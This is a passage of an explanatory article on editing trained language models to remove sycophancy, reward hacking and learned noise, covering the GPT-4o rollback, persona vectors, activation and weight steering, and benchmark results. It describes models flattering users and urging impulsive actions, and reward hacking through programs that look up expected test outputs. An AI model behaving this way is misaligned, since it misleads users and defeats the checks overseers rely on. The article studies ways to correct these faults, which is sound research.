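# Surgical edits to trained language models: removing sycophancy, reward hacking, learned noise and unwanted knowledge, and what is lost with them

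## What a surgical edit is and which faults it is meant to remove

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus. Post-training covers everything after that: fine-tuning on example answers, learning from human preferences, and reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes the higher-rated kind more likely. Post-training makes the model a usable assistant, but it also teaches it things that nobody wanted. The usual remedy is to train again with better data or a different scoring rule, which changes the whole model. A surgical edit, the proposed alternative, is a small change to a specific part of the model's internal computation, its stored parameters or its training signal, meant to alter one behaviour and leave everything else alone. The approach depends on interpretability,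 research that tries to work out what a model computes internally.

Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability research and tools, has argued most openly for such edits. Mark Bissell and Myra Deng, two of its staff, did so in a February 2026 interview on the Latent Space podcast, *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*. Deng named three faults: excessive sycophancy, strange reward-hacking behaviour, and the more mundane problem of a business's customised model picking up noise or missing the task. Bissell described the remedy as "surgical edits", in which an expert's feedback would directly change one behaviour. He suggested political bias in some Chinese models as another candidate, saying that one can see roughly where the bias sits in the model's internal space and might be able to extract it. A host asked whether OpenAI could have avoided its best-known sycophancy episode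 by working with Goodfire, and Deng thought so.

The interview coincided with a $150 million funding round, so it probably included some salesmanship, but both speakers were frank that the product fell short of the pitch. Goodfire's first product let customers steer a model by pushing its internal computation toward or away from a concept while it ran. Deng told Latent Space that this worked less well than prompting or fine-tuning the model. She also said that Goodfire wanted steering to be useful for more than style, and that something like legal reasoning would need breakthroughs in learning algorithms. Bissell called steering perhaps the most coarse-grained glimpse of what full control over a model's concepts would look like.

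### How post-training produces each fault

Sycophancy means giving a user's beliefs or wishes more weight than the evidence warrants. It can come from preference data. People compare two answers and pick the better one, but they sometimes choose the more pleasant answer over the more accurate one. Developers then train a reward model, a second network that predicts these choices, and use its predictions as the score in reinforcement learning. If the reward model has learned to score agreement higher, reinforcement learning trains the assistant to agree.

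Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure without doing the intended task. Suppose a developer trains a model to program and scores each attempt with automatic tests that cover only some inputs. A program that looks up the expected outputs earns the same score as one that works, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever came before a high score. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) classes a biased reward of this kind as a specification failure, because a correctly written checker would have distinguished the good outcome from the bad one. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Preference data offers no such checker, because the reward is supposed to reflect what people prefer. If people prefer agreement, a reward model that has learned this is working as designed.

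Learned noise is accidental content of the training data that a model absorbs along with the task. When a firm fine-tunes a model on its own support tickets, the tickets contain good answers but also names, stock phrases and coincidences, and the model can learn any of these to reduce its error on the examples. Bissell told Latent Space that a model can memorise its examples or learn the general rule behind them, and that a trainer with surgical access could make it learn the rule. One of the hosts then raised subliminal learning, and Bissell recalled its best-known example, in which a model trained only on number sequences written by another model developed a preference for owls. The effect seems to appear mostly between models that share the same starting weights. A person reading the numbers would have found no reference to owls, so cleaning the data by hand would not have helped.

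### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had recognised the problem. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

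The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback, which can favour agreeable answers, had probably amplified the shift. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. These explanations were early, and OpenAI published no experiment that retrained the model with one of the changes left out, so the thumbs data is a plausible but unproven cause.

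The update had mostly done well in OpenAI's pre-release tests. The small group of users who tried it liked it, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and OpenAI released the update anyway because of the good test results.

The repair was a rollback, which is not surgical because it removes everything else in the update along with the fault. Here that included work on memory and fresher data. A rollback also requires a good earlier version, and it can only return sycophancy to that version's level.

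### Does preference training create sycophancy or amplify it?

How easily sycophancy can be removed may depend on when in training it arises. If the last stage had introduced it, one might hope to find a small late change and reverse it. An older tendency would have developed alongside much else that the model does, and may be harder to remove separately.

Shapira and colleagues work out what optimisation against a reward does in the ideal case. Write π₀ for the model before preference training, r for the reward and β for the pressure applied. Training that maximises reward while staying close to π₀ yields a model that reweights the old answers:

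π(answer) ∝ π₀(answer) · exp(β · r(answer))

Now take a prompt in which the user holds a false belief. Let p be the share of the old model's answers that endorse it, and let m₁ and m₀ be the average of exp(β·r) over the endorsing and the correcting answers. The share of endorsing answers then changes by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where Z is the average over all answers. The sign depends only on whether the reward favours endorsement. The size depends heavily on p. If endorsing answers carry twice the weight of correcting ones, a model that endorsed the false belief 20% of the time moves to 33%, one that started at 1% moves to 2%, and one that started at 90% reaches about 95%. A model that never endorsed the belief would not begin to. On this account preference optimisation amplifies a tendency that it finds, and the bias that sets the direction comes from the reward.

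Reward models can score agreement with a user's mistake above a correction. Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken suggestion to factual questions, produced 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then drew several answers per prompt from an ordinary fine-tuned model and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Drawing more answers made the chosen answer more sycophantic on prompts where the reward leaned toward agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. The 30–40% does not measure how often users meet the problem, because the answers in the scoring test came from a model instructed to agree or to correct.

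In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) studied three small open models whose developers had released a copy after each training stage. They ran three sycophancy benchmarks on every copy. SycEval counts how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. The Perez benchmark counts how often it sides with an opinion the user has just expressed, where 50% would be neutral. ELEPHANT scores advice for undue validation, evasiveness and acceptance of the user's framing. The table gives the scores in per cent; "fine-tuned" means trained on example answers but not yet on preferences.

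| Benchmark | Model | Pre-trained | Fine-tuned | After preferences | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
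| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, and left it level or lowered it in the other five. Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training began. The largest late increase, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on the Perez benchmark, came after preference training, from a final round of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Yang and colleagues also identified a pattern in each model's computation that accompanies siding with the user, and measured how strongly samples of the training data activated it. In two of the three families, fine-tuning and preference data activated it about equally per example. But the models had seen between 7 and 43 times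 as many fine-tuning examples, and the four datasets that activated the pattern most strongly in every family were fine-tuning sets.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Preference training can amplify only a tendency the model already has, and Yang and colleagues show where that tendency comes from. Since the reward favors agreement on only a minority of the prompts that Shapira and colleagues scored, preference training could easily move an average score in either direction, as it did here. The preference data does carry the bias that Shapira and colleagues' theory requires, because in all three families the preferred answers scored higher on the internal gauge than the rejected ones. Also, a model that already sides with the user nine times in ten has little room to get worse.

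Preference training may still be partly responsible for sycophancy. The three models are small, and much of their fine-tuning data came from larger commercial models that had themselves gone through preference training, so human preferences may have entered indirectly. Yang and colleagues raise this possibility and cannot rule it out. The GPT-4o update also suggests that a change in the mix of rewards can make a deployed model visibly worse within a single release. Still, the evidence best supports the view that preference training amplifies sycophancy more often than it creates it, and that undoing the last stage of training would leave most of it in place.

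### What there is to edit

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed afterwards. Its activations are the numbers it computes from those weights anew for each text it processes. In a comparison for Latent Space, Bissell likened changing the weights to changing pipes, and changing the activations to changing the water that flows through them.

At each layer of the network, the activations for one word or word fragment form a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space of many dimensions. A direction is a vector in that space along which some concept or trait varies. The internal gauge that Yang and colleagues used was a direction, and they found it by subtraction. They took 450 items in which a fictional person states an opinion and then asks a question with two options, A and B. They ran the model on each item twice, once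 with the letter that agrees with the person and once with the other, recorded the activations a at that letter, and averaged the differences:

v = average of [a(agreeing letter) − a(disagreeing letter)]

Everything before the letter is identical within a pair and cancels out. The agreeing letter was A in exactly half of the items, so that v would not simply encode a tendency to answer A. Steering then adds or subtracts a multiple of v in the activations while the model runs. This also tests whether the model uses v, because an average difference can separate two sets of activations even if the model makes no use of it. There is reason to think the model uses the direction only if adding v makes it more sycophantic and subtracting v makes it less so.

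Unlike this method, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't require anyone to decide in advance what to look for. It is a small network that learns to represent a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. Engineers run a lot of text through the model, collect the activations and train the SAE on them. Then they label each feature by looking at the passages that activate it most. In a demonstration for Latent Space, Bissell strengthened feature 43205 in Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, while the model was searching a code base for a bug. The model began to reason and answer in Gen Z slang but kept using its software tools as before.

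Slang is easy to target, but other behaviours can be harder to isolate. Deng reported that when Goodfire tried to detect hallucinations, harmful intent or personal data, classifiers trained on SAE features often did worse than classifiers trained on the raw activations. The exception was a system for the Japanese retailer Rakuten, where the training data was noisy and the SAE features generalised better. In the same Latent Space interview, Bissell concluded that if you already know which behaviour you want to remove, it is often better to train a detector for it than to hope that an SAE isolates it. One of the hosts noted that an SAE might well split hallucination across twenty features. This is a problem for surgical edits, because an edit can be no more precise than the method used to locate the behaviour.

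An edit can target a model's activations, its weights or its training signal. An edit to activations acts while the model runs and is easy to reverse, but someone has to apply it on every run. An edit to weights changes the stored model, so every copy made afterwards includes it. An edit to the training signal changes what the model learns, and Goodfire has been moving toward using interpretability in this way.

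Shapira and colleagues derive an edit of this last type for sycophancy. On prompts that contain a false belief, they subtract a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that endorses it, with

λ = max(0, (1/β) · log(m₁/m₀))

Where the reward already favours correction, λ is zero and nothing changes. Elsewhere the penalty exactly cancels the reward's bias towards agreement. They prove that the resulting model is the closest to what ordinary preference training would have produced, among all models no more sycophantic than the starting one. This gives a precise definition of a minimal edit, but the proof assumes ideal training, and the paper does not train a model with the penalty. In practice the penalty needs a detector of agreement, which will make mistakes that a model under optimisation pressure may learn to exploit. The penalty also only stops sycophancy from rising, so it would leave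 models like those in the table, which were sycophantic before preference training began, as sycophantic as they were.

### Three questions for any edit

**Does the fault disappear on inputs unlike those used to find it?** Researchers locate a fault with a particular set of examples, often artificial ones such as the lettered choices above, while users meet it in other forms. An edit that removes one form of sycophancy may well leave others in place, since different forms can change in opposite directions. Between pre-training and the final version, SmolLM3's benchmark score for abandoning a correct answer under pressure fell from 65.9% to 42.6%, while its score for sycophantic advice rose from 41.2% to 74.5%.

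Collateral damage is the loss of abilities or knowledge that the edit should not have touched. Bissell gave Latent Space the example of a model that stops inventing facts but can no longer write fiction. Such damage is easy to miss because a test suite covers only what somebody thought to include. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's suite had no test for sycophancy.

**Does the fault return?** An edit can remove a behaviour or only suppress it, and the two look the same until something disturbs the model. Researchers tell them apart with a relearning test, in which they briefly train the edited model further. If the old behaviour returns much faster than a model could learn it from scratch, most of it was still there. Ordinary product development tests an edit in a similar way, because it also involves further training. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the model's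 first year, each with new post-training, so an edit to a commercial model would have to survive retraining every few months.

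## Subtracting a sycophancy direction from a model's activations

The simplest way to use a direction against sycophancy is to subtract it while the model runs, without further training. The direction described above, an average difference in activations between two forced answer letters, comes from contrastive activation addition (CAA), the standard way of steering against sycophancy. CAA needs labelled answer pairs for every behaviour, often hundreds of them. It also reads the activations when the model picks a letter, whereas users usually get several paragraphs. In 2025 Chen and colleagues proposed a more general method, persona vectors, which uses answers the model writes freely.

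### How a persona vector works

The recipe starts from the name of a trait and a description of it. An automated pipeline turns these into pairs of system prompts, one to bring the trait out and one to suppress it, and into questions that give the trait a chance to show. In the version that Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Steering at the Source*, there are five pairs of prompts and 20 questions, so the model writes 200 answers. For each answer one averages the activations h at a chosen layer over all the words of the answer. The persona vector is then

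v = average of h (trait brought out) − average of h (trait suppressed)

To suppress the trait, one replaces h with h − αv at every word the model writes, where α sets the strength.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the flattering answers average (5, 2) and the candid ones (1, −1). The difference is v = (4, 3), which has length 5. When the model is about to flatter a user, its activation might be (6, 3). Its position along v is (6×4 + 3×3)/5 = 6.6, further along than the average flattering answer. Subtracting v once (α = 1) gives (2, 0), whose position is 1.6, much closer to the candid answers.

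The vector contains everything that differed on average between the two sets of answers. If the flattering answers were also warmer or more confident, subtracting the vector will remove some warmth or confidence too.

Chen and colleagues focused on sycophancy, hallucination (making up facts) and a trait they called "evil" in two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They fine-tuned the models on data that made these traits worse. Wrong answers to maths problems, for instance, raised all three. Another language model scored how strongly each response showed a trait, from 0 to 100. Subtracting a trait's vector after fine-tuning reversed the unwanted changes but also lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

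In a later experiment, the same team fine-tuned the Qwen model on 1,000 facts more recent than its training data, each reworded 20 times. Its accuracy on these facts rose from about 6% to 93%, but it also became more likely to invent things. Subtracting a hallucination vector with α = 2 brought the hallucination score back to its original level of about 20. However, accuracy on the new facts fell to 37%, so the model lost nearly two thirds of what it had just learned. Its MMLU score also dropped substantially.

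The team's explanation was that true facts new to the model and invented ones both lie outside what it originally learned, so training on new facts may teach it to state things even when its confidence is low. A vector that suppresses invention would then also suppress the new facts. If so, choosing α more carefully would not fully solve the problem, because inventing facts and stating newly learned ones partly share a direction.

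### Adding the unwanted direction during fine-tuning

Preventative steering reverses the procedure. Chen and colleagues added the vector for the bad trait, v, to the activations during fine-tuning and removed it afterward, which they compared to a vaccine. Suppose that fitting the training data requires the activations to move 3 units along v. In ordinary fine-tuning, the weights learn to produce all 3 units, and the model keeps the trait. If the trainer supplies 3 units by adding the vector, the weights have nothing left to learn along v, and the trait does not appear once the vector is removed. If the trainer supplies only 2 units, the weights learn the remaining 1.

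The finished model runs without any added vector, which may explain why it is damaged less. In the experiment with new facts, preventative steering at a strength of 1.25 also returned hallucination to its original level, but accuracy on the facts stayed at 79% and the MMLU score hardly changed. The 14-point loss in accuracy is still about a sixth of what the model would otherwise have learned.

Chen and colleagues claimed "little-to-no degradation" in capabilities, as measured by MMLU. A reader of their summary asked whether the results supported this claim. The reader pointed out that at a steering strength of 1.0, the score for evil fell from about 90 to about 50 while MMLU fell from about 58% to about 50%. Guessing gets 25% on MMLU's four-option questions, so the model lost about a quarter of its margin over guessing, which is a large loss for removing less than half of the trait. However,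 the reader named neither the model nor the chart. If the figures came from the runs that subtracted the vector after training, they only confirm a side effect that the team had already reported.

Another reader suggested that preventative steering might do more harm on ordinary training data, where there is no bad trait to prevent. The team tested this by fine-tuning a model on correct answers to medical questions while steering with the evil vector at a strength of 3.0. The model scored 72.3% on MMLU, compared with 72.4% before fine-tuning and 68.8% after fine-tuning without the vector. The rate of medical mistakes fell from 12% to 4% with or without the vector, so the vector did not stop the model from learning the task.

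The researchers then repeated the test more systematically, adding a set of answers that the model had written itself. MMLU scores again changed very little. Sycophancy and hallucination scores fell from above zero before training to about zero. This fits the arithmetic above, because if the data require no movement along v and the trainer supplies 2 units, the weights can fit the data only by learning −2. Preventative steering can therefore push a trait below its starting level, which is useful here because most sycophancy is present before preference training begins. It might also push too far, and an MMLU score would not show whether the model had become needlessly disagreeable.

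These follow-ups suggest that preventative steering is unlikely to cause a large general loss, at least in a model of this size. But preventative steering can help a model that has already been trained only if its developer is willing to fine-tune it again.

### Why constant subtraction does harm

The formula h − αv subtracts the same amount whatever the model is doing. In the example above, an activation of (1, −1) is typical of a candid answer, and its position along v is 0.2. Subtracting v turns it into (−3, −4), whose position is −4.8. The edit has moved a harmless activation far from those typical of either flattering or candid answers, into a region the model may never have reached during training.

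Hassani, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *THESIS-MoE*, tested whether this explains the damage. They used three mixture-of-experts models, in which each word passes through only a few of many sub-networks, the experts. Every test item came in two versions, one in which the user states an opinion and one without it. A model can agree with a user simply because the user is right, so the researchers measured the change that the opinion causes. Let s be the model's score for the answer that agrees with the user minus its score for the other answer. The belief push is

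Δ = s(with the opinion) − s(without it)

and an ideal edit brings it to zero.

To find their direction d, they held the answer fixed, varied only whether the opinion was present, and averaged the difference in activations. CAA instead holds the opinion fixed and varies the answer, so its direction may partly encode which answer the model gave. They then swapped activations between the two versions of an item to find the components responsible for the effect. They kept a component if inserting its opinion-free activation into the opinion run reduced the push, and inserting its opinion-run activation into the opinion-free run produced one. All the attention and expert blocks they selected were in the upper half of the network.

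At these components they compared two edits. With d̂ for the direction scaled to length 1, o for a component's output and c for the strength, the edits are

constant: o ← o − c · ‖d‖ · d̂

conditional: o ← o − c · (o·d̂) · d̂

The term o·d̂ is the position of the activation along the direction. With c = 1, the conditional edit moves the flattering activation (6, 3) from the example by 6.6 units and the candid one by only 0.2. Hassani and colleagues also trained a gate, a small switch at each component that decides from the activation how strongly to intervene. (Activation capping, a variant that returns with reward hacking, does nothing until the activation passes a threshold.)

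The table shows how much of the belief push each edit removed, and each edited model's scores as a percentage of its scores before the edit. GSM8K is a set of school-level maths problems, and TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Edit | Model | Push removed | GSM8K | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | OLMoE | 42% | 72% | 92% | 101% |
| Constant | Qwen1.5-MoE | 31% | 65% | 93% | 98% |
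| Constant | Granite | 38% | 75% | 99% | 93% |
| Conditional | OLMoE | 77% | 100% | 86% | 102% |
| Conditional | Qwen1.5-MoE | 87% | 92% | 85% | 86% |
| Conditional | Granite | 60% | 103% | 80% | 66% |
| Learned gate | OLMoE | 90% | 115% | 82% | 98% |
| Learned gate | Qwen1.5-MoE | 63% | 111% | 85% | 96% |
| Learned gate | Granite | 32% | 115% | 89% | 96% |

The conditional edit removed much more of the push than the constant one and largely kept the maths score. But the three models kept only 80–86% of their original MMLU scores, compared with 92–99% under the constant edit. Granite also lost a third of its TruthfulQA score. These results are hard to reconcile with Hassani and colleagues' conclusion that the conditional methods generally keep MMLU and TruthfulQA near their original level. The conditional edit may have done some of the extra damage because it removed more sycophancy, since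 the two edits were not compared at equal removal.

Their results only partly support the explanation that constant subtraction harms a model by acting when no sycophancy is present. It seems to hold for the maths problems. MMLU questions contain no user opinion either, so an edit that responds to the activation should not have affected them, but it did. One possible reason is that activations on ordinary exam questions also have a component along d̂, for reasons unrelated to any user's opinion. The conditional edit removes this component as if it were sycophancy, and at strengths above 1, which the researchers also tried, it reverses the component's sign.

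The maths result is also weaker than it looks. Every edit acted only at the position where the model chooses between the offered answers, and GSM8K was scored in this multiple-choice form too. The models never wrote out a solution under the edit, so its effect on a long chain of reasoning is untested.

### Does subtraction make a model doubt users who are right?

An edit that reduces agreement might also make a model reject true statements. *Playing Devil's Advocate*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, says in its conference abstract that vectors for sceptical personas reduce sycophancy and, "unlike CAA", maintain accuracy when the user is correct. The authors have since withdrawn the comparison with CAA.

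Kelkar, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, steered two larger models, Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B. Their main test used philosophical questions, on which a user's opinion can hardly be shown to be wrong, so they checked accuracy separately by giving Qwen 16 statements, half true and half false, such as "2+2=4" and "water is an element". A keyword-matching program marked 9 of the 16 responses correct under CAA and 12 without steering. In a revised version of the paper, they report that an AI model regraded the saved responses by meaning and marked all 16 correct both with and without CAA. The keyword program had, for example, marked as evasive a response that plainly agreed that 2+2=4.

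This removes the evidence that CAA lowers accuracy, but it doesn't show that CAA is harmless. Sixteen easy statements were not enough to detect a moderate loss, the AI grader was not blind to which condition produced each response, and many of the saved responses were cut off at 500 characters. None of the statements tested whether a steered model still changes its answer when a user offers a good argument. Losing that ability is also a concern with edits to the weights.

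The other results bear on whether there is a single sycophancy direction. Without steering, Gemma sided with the user on about 60% of the philosophical questions and Qwen on 84%. CAA lowered these rates by 8.9 and 20.9 percentage points. A vector for the role of a sceptic, which other researchers had extracted without any sycophancy data, lowered them by 9.6 and 18.1 points. Yet the role vectors were nearly perpendicular to the CAA direction. The absolute value of their cosine with it stayed below 0.17, where 1 would mean identical directions and 0 unrelated ones. Steering in quite different directions can therefore reduce agreement with the user by similar amounts.

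Some of the effect may not depend on the direction. When Kelkar and colleagues applied ten random vectors to Qwen at the strength they used for CAA, the model's preference for the agreeing answer fell by an average of 1.10 on their logarithmic scale, against 1.97 for CAA. The effects of the random vectors varied widely, and they reduced the share of agreeing answers by only 5.3 points on average, so CAA clearly adds something. But without a random control, researchers who see sycophancy drop could mistake a general disturbance of the model for a precise edit.

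### Steering three attention heads

Another way to limit the damage is to intervene in fewer places. Researchers normally add persona vectors to the residual stream, the running total of the outputs of the network's components. Later components read from this total, so a vector added there reaches all of them. Izawa and colleagues suspected that this caused the incoherent text, and looked for the place where the trait first enters the stream.

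The researchers extracted persona vectors before and after each component to find where the direction changed. In both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the direction turned sharply at one attention layer and stayed much the same afterwards. Attention layers have many heads, each carrying information from earlier words to the current one. They ranked the heads by how much each contributed to the layer's persona vector, and three heads in each model stood out.

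They then compared five places to intervene, using the best trait score each could reach while a judge rated the text's coherence at least 80 out of 100. They tested both strengthening and suppressing six traits, including sycophancy. Steering only the heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 conditions in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama. The three exceptions in Llama involved strengthening evil, sycophancy or hallucination, so steering only the heads was still the best way to suppress all six traits in that model.

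The same three heads stood out for every trait, from sycophancy to humour, so Izawa and colleagues call them style modulation heads. Editing them seems to avoid the parts of the network that store knowledge, but it still changes components that all the personas share. Only the subtracted vector makes the edit specific to sycophancy. In the suppression tests, the model also displayed the traits because its system prompt instructed it to, and such behaviour may be easier to counteract than a habit acquired in training. In two larger models, the researchers found such heads spread over several layers.

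Their measurements also cast doubt on MMLU as a test of collateral damage. When they steered the residual stream at one layer, MMLU changed by no more than 0.5% for five of the six traits, even at strengths where the model no longer wrote coherent text. MMLU is multiple choice, and a model can apparently still pick the right letter when it can't write a sensible paragraph. The persona-vector team did see MMLU fall under subtraction, but in their follow-up they had steered every layer at once, which may explain the difference. Either way, a stable MMLU score is weak evidence that an edit, including preventative steering, has left the model intact.

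### Comparison with prompting

Users can also change a model's behavior by asking for the change in a prompt. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with steering and fine-tuning on 500 concepts, using the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. The aim was to make the model include a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in answers to unrelated requests. A judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points each for the presence of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer scored 0 if it ignored the concept or was gibberish.

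Prompting scored 0.894 on average, and the best kind of fine-tuning scored 0.741. Directions computed by subtracting averages, as in persona vectors and CAA, scored 0.239, and features from sparse autoencoders scored 0.165. When the task was to *detect* whether a text contained a concept, the directions did slightly better than prompting, while the sparse-autoencoder features again did much worse than both. A direction can therefore detect a trait well even if it controls the trait poorly, which may be a reason to use directions to decide when to intervene, as the conditional edits do.

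Later work has narrowed the gap in some cases. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled data to choose and name sparse autoencoder features, which brought the autoencoders' performance close to that of one of the fine-tuning methods. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that steering can match or beat prompting when the target is broad, but falls well behind as the target becomes more specific. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) noticed that a prompt changes the activations by different amounts at different words. They trained a steering method to imitate this, and it compared well with prompting on AxBench and on personas, but not on complex instructions.

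Results from SteerScope, a newer benchmark that Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, suggest that such gains come with more side effects. The benchmark covers 23 methods on the same two Gemma models and adds tests of knowledge, maths, safety, bias and truthfulness. Every steering method that had a stronger effect than prompting also did more damage overall. On the smaller model, the best version of Heyman and Vandeputte's method raised the presence of the concept by 1.31 points out of 2 and lowered relevance by 0.48, while prompting raised the concept's presence by 0.96 and lowered relevance by 0.11. The plain average difference raised the concept's presence by only 0.31, and lowered relevance by 0.27 and fluency by 0.26.

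SteerScope also tested the methods, all built on English examples, with requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The average difference had the same effect on the concept as it did in English, but it reduced relevance and fluency by more than twice as much. An edit could therefore pass a test of whether it still works on unfamiliar inputs, yet do considerably more harm on those inputs.

We can't assume that prompting's lead on the two benchmarks extends to sycophancy, because both mostly test adding a concept to a model's answers, and removing sycophancy is a different task. In the one direct comparison, Hassani and colleagues told their three models to be objective, and the belief push rose by 29% in OLMoE, 8% in Qwen1.5-MoE and 24% in Granite. Constant subtraction reduced it, though with side effects. The models are small and date from 2024, and the researchers report only one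 such instruction, so a better prompt or a stronger model might well reverse the result.

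## Changing weights against sycophancy with paired fine-tunes or a few neurons

Two recent methods edit a model's weights to reduce sycophancy, so the edit doesn't have to be reapplied on every run. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (Fierro and Roger, 2025) proposes contrastive weight steering, which compares two fine-tuned copies of a model without examining what either computes. *A Few Bad Neurons* (O'Brien, Seto and colleagues, 2026) relies more on interpretability, using a sparse autoencoder to choose about 3% of a model's neurons and training only those.

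### Subtracting one fine-tune from another

Contrastive weight steering builds on task vectors, which Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. A task vector is the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights, τ = θ₁ − θ₀, where θ₀ is the original weights and θ₁ is the fine-tuned weights. Adding τ to the original model gives it the new behaviour, and subtracting τ moves it away from that behaviour. To make a model less toxic, for example, one fine-tunes a copy on toxic text and subtracts the resulting change from the original weights.

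However, a fine-tune on flattering answers teaches more than flattery. The copy also picks up the length, style and topics of the training answers, and subtracting τ pushes against those too. Fierro and Roger therefore fine-tune two copies, one on examples of the behaviour (θ⁺) and one on examples of its opposite (θ⁻), and compute

θ_new = θ₀ − k · (θ⁺ − θ⁻)

where k sets the strength. Anything that both fine-tunes changed in the same way drops out of the difference.

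In a toy model with only two weights, (5, 5), the first affects the length of its answers and the second affects how readily it agrees. Training on flattering answers changes the weights by (2, 3), and training on candid answers changes them by (2, −1). Both sets contain long answers, so both runs raise the first weight by 2. The difference between the two changes is (0, 4), and subtracting half of it (k = 0.5) from the original weights gives (5, 3). The edited model agrees less and writes at the same length as before. Subtracting half of the flattering change alone would give (4, 3.5), which also shortens the answers.

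Fierro and Roger report that weight steering often generalises further than activation steering, giving more control over behaviour on unfamiliar inputs before general abilities suffer. They also found that it reduced the sycophancy models had gained during fine-tuning for a task, while preserving their improvement on that task.

### An independent comparison

Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, used contrastive weight steering as a baseline for their own method. They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They generated flattering and candid answers with the persona-vector procedure, then trained one copy of the model on the flattering answers and another on the candid ones, for at most 100 steps each. To test the edit, they told the model to be sycophantic while it answered 20 questions, and a judge model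 scored its answers from 0 to 100.

Their own method turns a persona vector directly into a weight change, without fine-tuning. A weight matrix W turns an input x into Wx. The edit replaces W with W − α·s·qᵀ, where s is the persona vector scaled to length 1 and q is a vector computed from W and the average input. This subtracts α(q·x)s from the output, so the size of the change depends on the input, unlike in ordinary steering.

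| Edit | Llama: sycophancy | Llama: MMLU | Llama: GSM8K | Qwen: sycophancy | Qwen: MMLU | Qwen: GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1 | 68.3 | 77.1 | 64.7 | 71.8 | 78.5 |
| Activation steering | 53.7 | 68.1 | 76.3 | 10.9 | 71.5 | 75.6 |
| Single task vector | 32.3 | 67.0 | 76.7 | 10.5 | 71.7 | 79.8 |
| Contrastive weight steering | 24.9 | 68.0 | 77.6 | 5.8 | 71.4 | 80.4 |
| Training-free weight edit | 14.6 | 68.4 | 77.0 | 3.1 | 71.7 | 78.7 |

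All three weight edits reduced sycophancy more than activation steering did, with little or no loss on the two capability tests. These results support Fierro and Roger's claim, and they come from researchers with no reason to favour the pair's method. They may overstate the gap in Llama, though, because the steering strength that Perin and colleagues selected there was the largest they tried, and a stronger setting might have done better.

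The two kinds of edit may behave differently because of how the network is structured. Each block takes an input x and outputs x + F(x). *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) points out that fine-tuning the block changes F(x) but not x, while steering after the block acts on the sum. Each can therefore produce changes that the other can't.

The table mostly measures how well an edited model resists a system prompt telling it to flatter, since both models scored only about 4 out of 100 on these questions without that instruction. Perin and colleagues also tested their training-free edit on the Perez benchmark of agreement with users' opinions. In Llama, the edit that had cut the sycophancy score from 92 to 15 lowered agreement from 95% to 92% on questions about language research, from 91% to 88% on philosophy and from 83% to 75% on politics. In Qwen, agreement fell from 93% to 88% on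 language research and by about 1 point on philosophy, but did not fall on politics. The edit reduced this kind of sycophancy much less than the prompted kind, so it did not remove sycophancy in general, though Perin and colleagues call the method robust on unfamiliar inputs because most scores moved in the expected direction. They did not repeat this test with contrastive weight steering.

They also didn't test the simplest alternative, which is to fine-tune a copy of the model on the candid answers and use it as it is, so their results don't show whether the subtraction improves on ordinary fine-tuning.

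### When the two fine-tunes do not cancel

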